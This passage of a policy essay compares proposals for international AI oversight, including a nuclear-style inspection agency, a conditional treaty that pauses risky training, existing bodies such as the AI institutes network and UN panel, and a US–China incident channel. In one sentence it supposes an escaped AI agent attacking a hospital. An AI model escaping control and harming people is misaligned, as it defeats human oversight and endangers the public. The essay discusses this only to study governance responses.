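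Knowing where the chips are is less informative than knowing where the uranium is. Enriching uranium leaves physical traces that inspectors can collect, but a chip doing forbidden training looks much like one answering customers' questions unless the inspector learns something about the computation. Uranium also can't be in two places at once. A thief could copy the 800 gigabytes of Calder's weights over a fast connection in about 11 minutes, and Calder would still have the original:

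6,400 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 640 seconds

Running a stolen copy of a model would take far fewer chips than training the model did. The computation needed to produce a dangerous model also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics.

Belfield answers that inspectors should concentrate on training, which needs expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. This is a good answer for the next very large training run, but not for models that already exist or for small developers using efficient methods. Belfield accepts that the plan would also be much less attractive if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

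Copying the nuclear system's inspection rules would also be a serious mistake. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons, so an AI equivalent would exempt the United States and China. The IAEA, founded in 1957, also did not agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

### A treaty that can pause training

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a "conditional AI safety treaty". Developers could train a model above a compute threshold only under close oversight. Government AI institutes would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to some or all of their internals. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the developer's home government would have to pause the work.

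Accredited private auditors would examine the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would verify their customers' identities and report how much computing power those customers used. To find undeclared projects, officials would trace chip sales through customs and financial records, look for data centres using satellite images and electricity data, and carry out inspections, some at short notice when they suspected a breach.

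| | State certification | Nuclear-style agency | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors examine | A state's AI laws and how it enforces them | Developers' compliance, data centres and chips | Models in training, developers' practices and chip supply |
| Who inspects | The organisation; national regulators inspect companies | The agency | Government institutes and private auditors, perhaps with an international inspectorate |
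| Consequence of failure | Lost access to markets, and perhaps to chips | Lost access to advanced chips | The home government pauses training |
| China's place | Could join | Probably outside at first | Must take part |

The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, which would close a large gap but make agreement much harder. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect progress on governing it to be slow.

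The decision to pause would also rest on tests whose results are often unclear. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that evaluations can't easily prove a model dangerous either. A model that answers difficult biology questions, for example, may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade a sceptical official, such as a randomised trial of whether novices with the model get further than those without it. Until such tests exist, an institute will find it hard to tell its own government to stop a project worth billions, especially if a rival country's project continues.

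### The lighter hosts that already exist

Governments have already created four bodies or arrangements that could take on part of this work. None of them inspects companies or states.

| Host | Members | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Ten at its launch: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States | Develop and compare ways of testing advanced AI |
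| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years | Report yearly on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, without prescribing policy |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | Meet yearly to discuss AI governance |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Exchange views on risks and benefits; set up a channel for incidents |

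The network of institutes has the most relevant technical skills. It first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its British and American members had already jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The network could write common test methods and serve as the treaty's technical staff, but it has no authority over developers, and China isn't a member. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues noted that China had no single official institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

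The UN General Assembly created the scientific panel and the global dialogue in August 2025, and both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 over American opposition. The dialogue's first two meetings were set for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could help governments agree on which capabilities are dangerous, much as shared scientific reports helped climate negotiations. But yearly reports and meetings are too slow for responding to incidents.

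The US–China dialogue is the only one of the four designed for an emergency. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September statements, which promise much the same things, although the US calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Trump and Xi planned to take the idea further at a Pacific summit on 18 and 19 November, and quotes an investor's doubts about whether the text defines an "incident". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

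Paul Triolo, a China specialist, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no such federal rule, so American officials might learn from China about an attack on a Chinese hospital. Even then, the channel would be valuable if it let them say quickly that an escaped AI agent was responsible and nobody had ordered the attack.

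### Problems that any host would face

An organisation can't keep its standards current without knowing what the best developers can do, and some of that is secret. If an American laboratory found a way to train models with a tenth of the computation, the organisation should lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but explaining why would tell rivals that the method exists. After inspectors discovered secret nuclear sites in Iraq in the 1990s, the IAEA began to consider intelligence from member states. It let only a few staff see the intelligence and allowed governments to brief its director privately. Trager and colleagues suggest similar procedures for AI. A state could also recommend a new standard without giving its reasons, though other members might suspect that it was trying to hold back their companies.

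The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. The American state laws and the EU's act also define incidents differently. A host organisation could set a common minimum and let members set stricter rules, as aviation authorities do.

An institute may have the clearance and access to examine only models from its own country, so other countries would have to accept its results. Under its aviation law, China recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the issuing country's requirements at least match ICAO's minimum. Members could similarly accept one another's AI audits if the auditing country's requirements met an agreed international minimum, and let a second institute repeat a sample of the tests.

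Countries that agreed on test results could still disagree about whether a model is safe enough. The US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 even though, by Anthropic's account, official testers had found no broad way around its safeguards. Countries that had accepted the American test results would still have had to decide whether to accept the suspension.

The United States would be as hard to discipline in a new organisation as in a G7 peer review. If it broke the rules and lost its certificate, other members would have to give up many of the best models. The IAEA has a similar weakness, since it refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and three other states can veto a response. Reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for the leading nuclear states, might persuade them to join but would make them even harder to punish.

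Diplomats can set up a new organisation quickly when the main powers want one. Representatives of 52 governments wrote the convention that created ICAO in about a month in late 1944. Trager and colleagues think governments could agree on the structure of an AI organisation within six months of a summit. They also note that the bodies that manage internet addresses and many industrial standards began without a treaty. But training auditors and agreeing on tests takes much longer than writing a charter.

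A small group of allies could start sooner and share secrets more easily than a body with many members. Belfield expects the agency to begin with American allies and without China, partly because of fears about espionage. Scholefield and colleagues consider both the United States and China essential. They disagree partly because they want their institutions to do different things. Allies can usefully agree on tests and chip security by themselves, but a pause that binds only one of the two leading countries would probably collapse. A small group could reduce resentment by publishing its standards and admitting any state that met them, while keeping stricter rules and more sensitive information among close allies.

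### Is a new body worth creating?

Supporters of a new organisation can point out that neither the G7 nor the Council of Europe can make access to foreign markets depend on good oversight of AI. Without such a link, a government that regulates strictly may lose business to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A study of international treaties by Hoffman and others, which Trager and colleagues cite, found that agreements with trade or financial enforcement were the most likely to achieve their aims. A new body could also inspect companies on behalf of countries that will never be able to afford their own institute.

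The most serious objection is that there is too little national oversight to certify. Trager and colleagues assumed in 2023 that the leading AI states would soon adopt licensing or something close to it. Three years later, neither US federal law nor the EU's AI Act requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. If the organisation opened now and made licensing its standard, as they suggest, probably neither the United States nor any EU country would qualify. It would have to exclude its most important potential members or weaken the standard until the certificate meant very little.

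A new organisation would have better prospects if a few large markets passed compatible laws first. If the EU, Britain and Japan all required the same independent audits, for example, American developers would have a strong commercial reason to undergo them even if the US government did not join. The organisation could then start by checking whether those governments enforced their shared rules.
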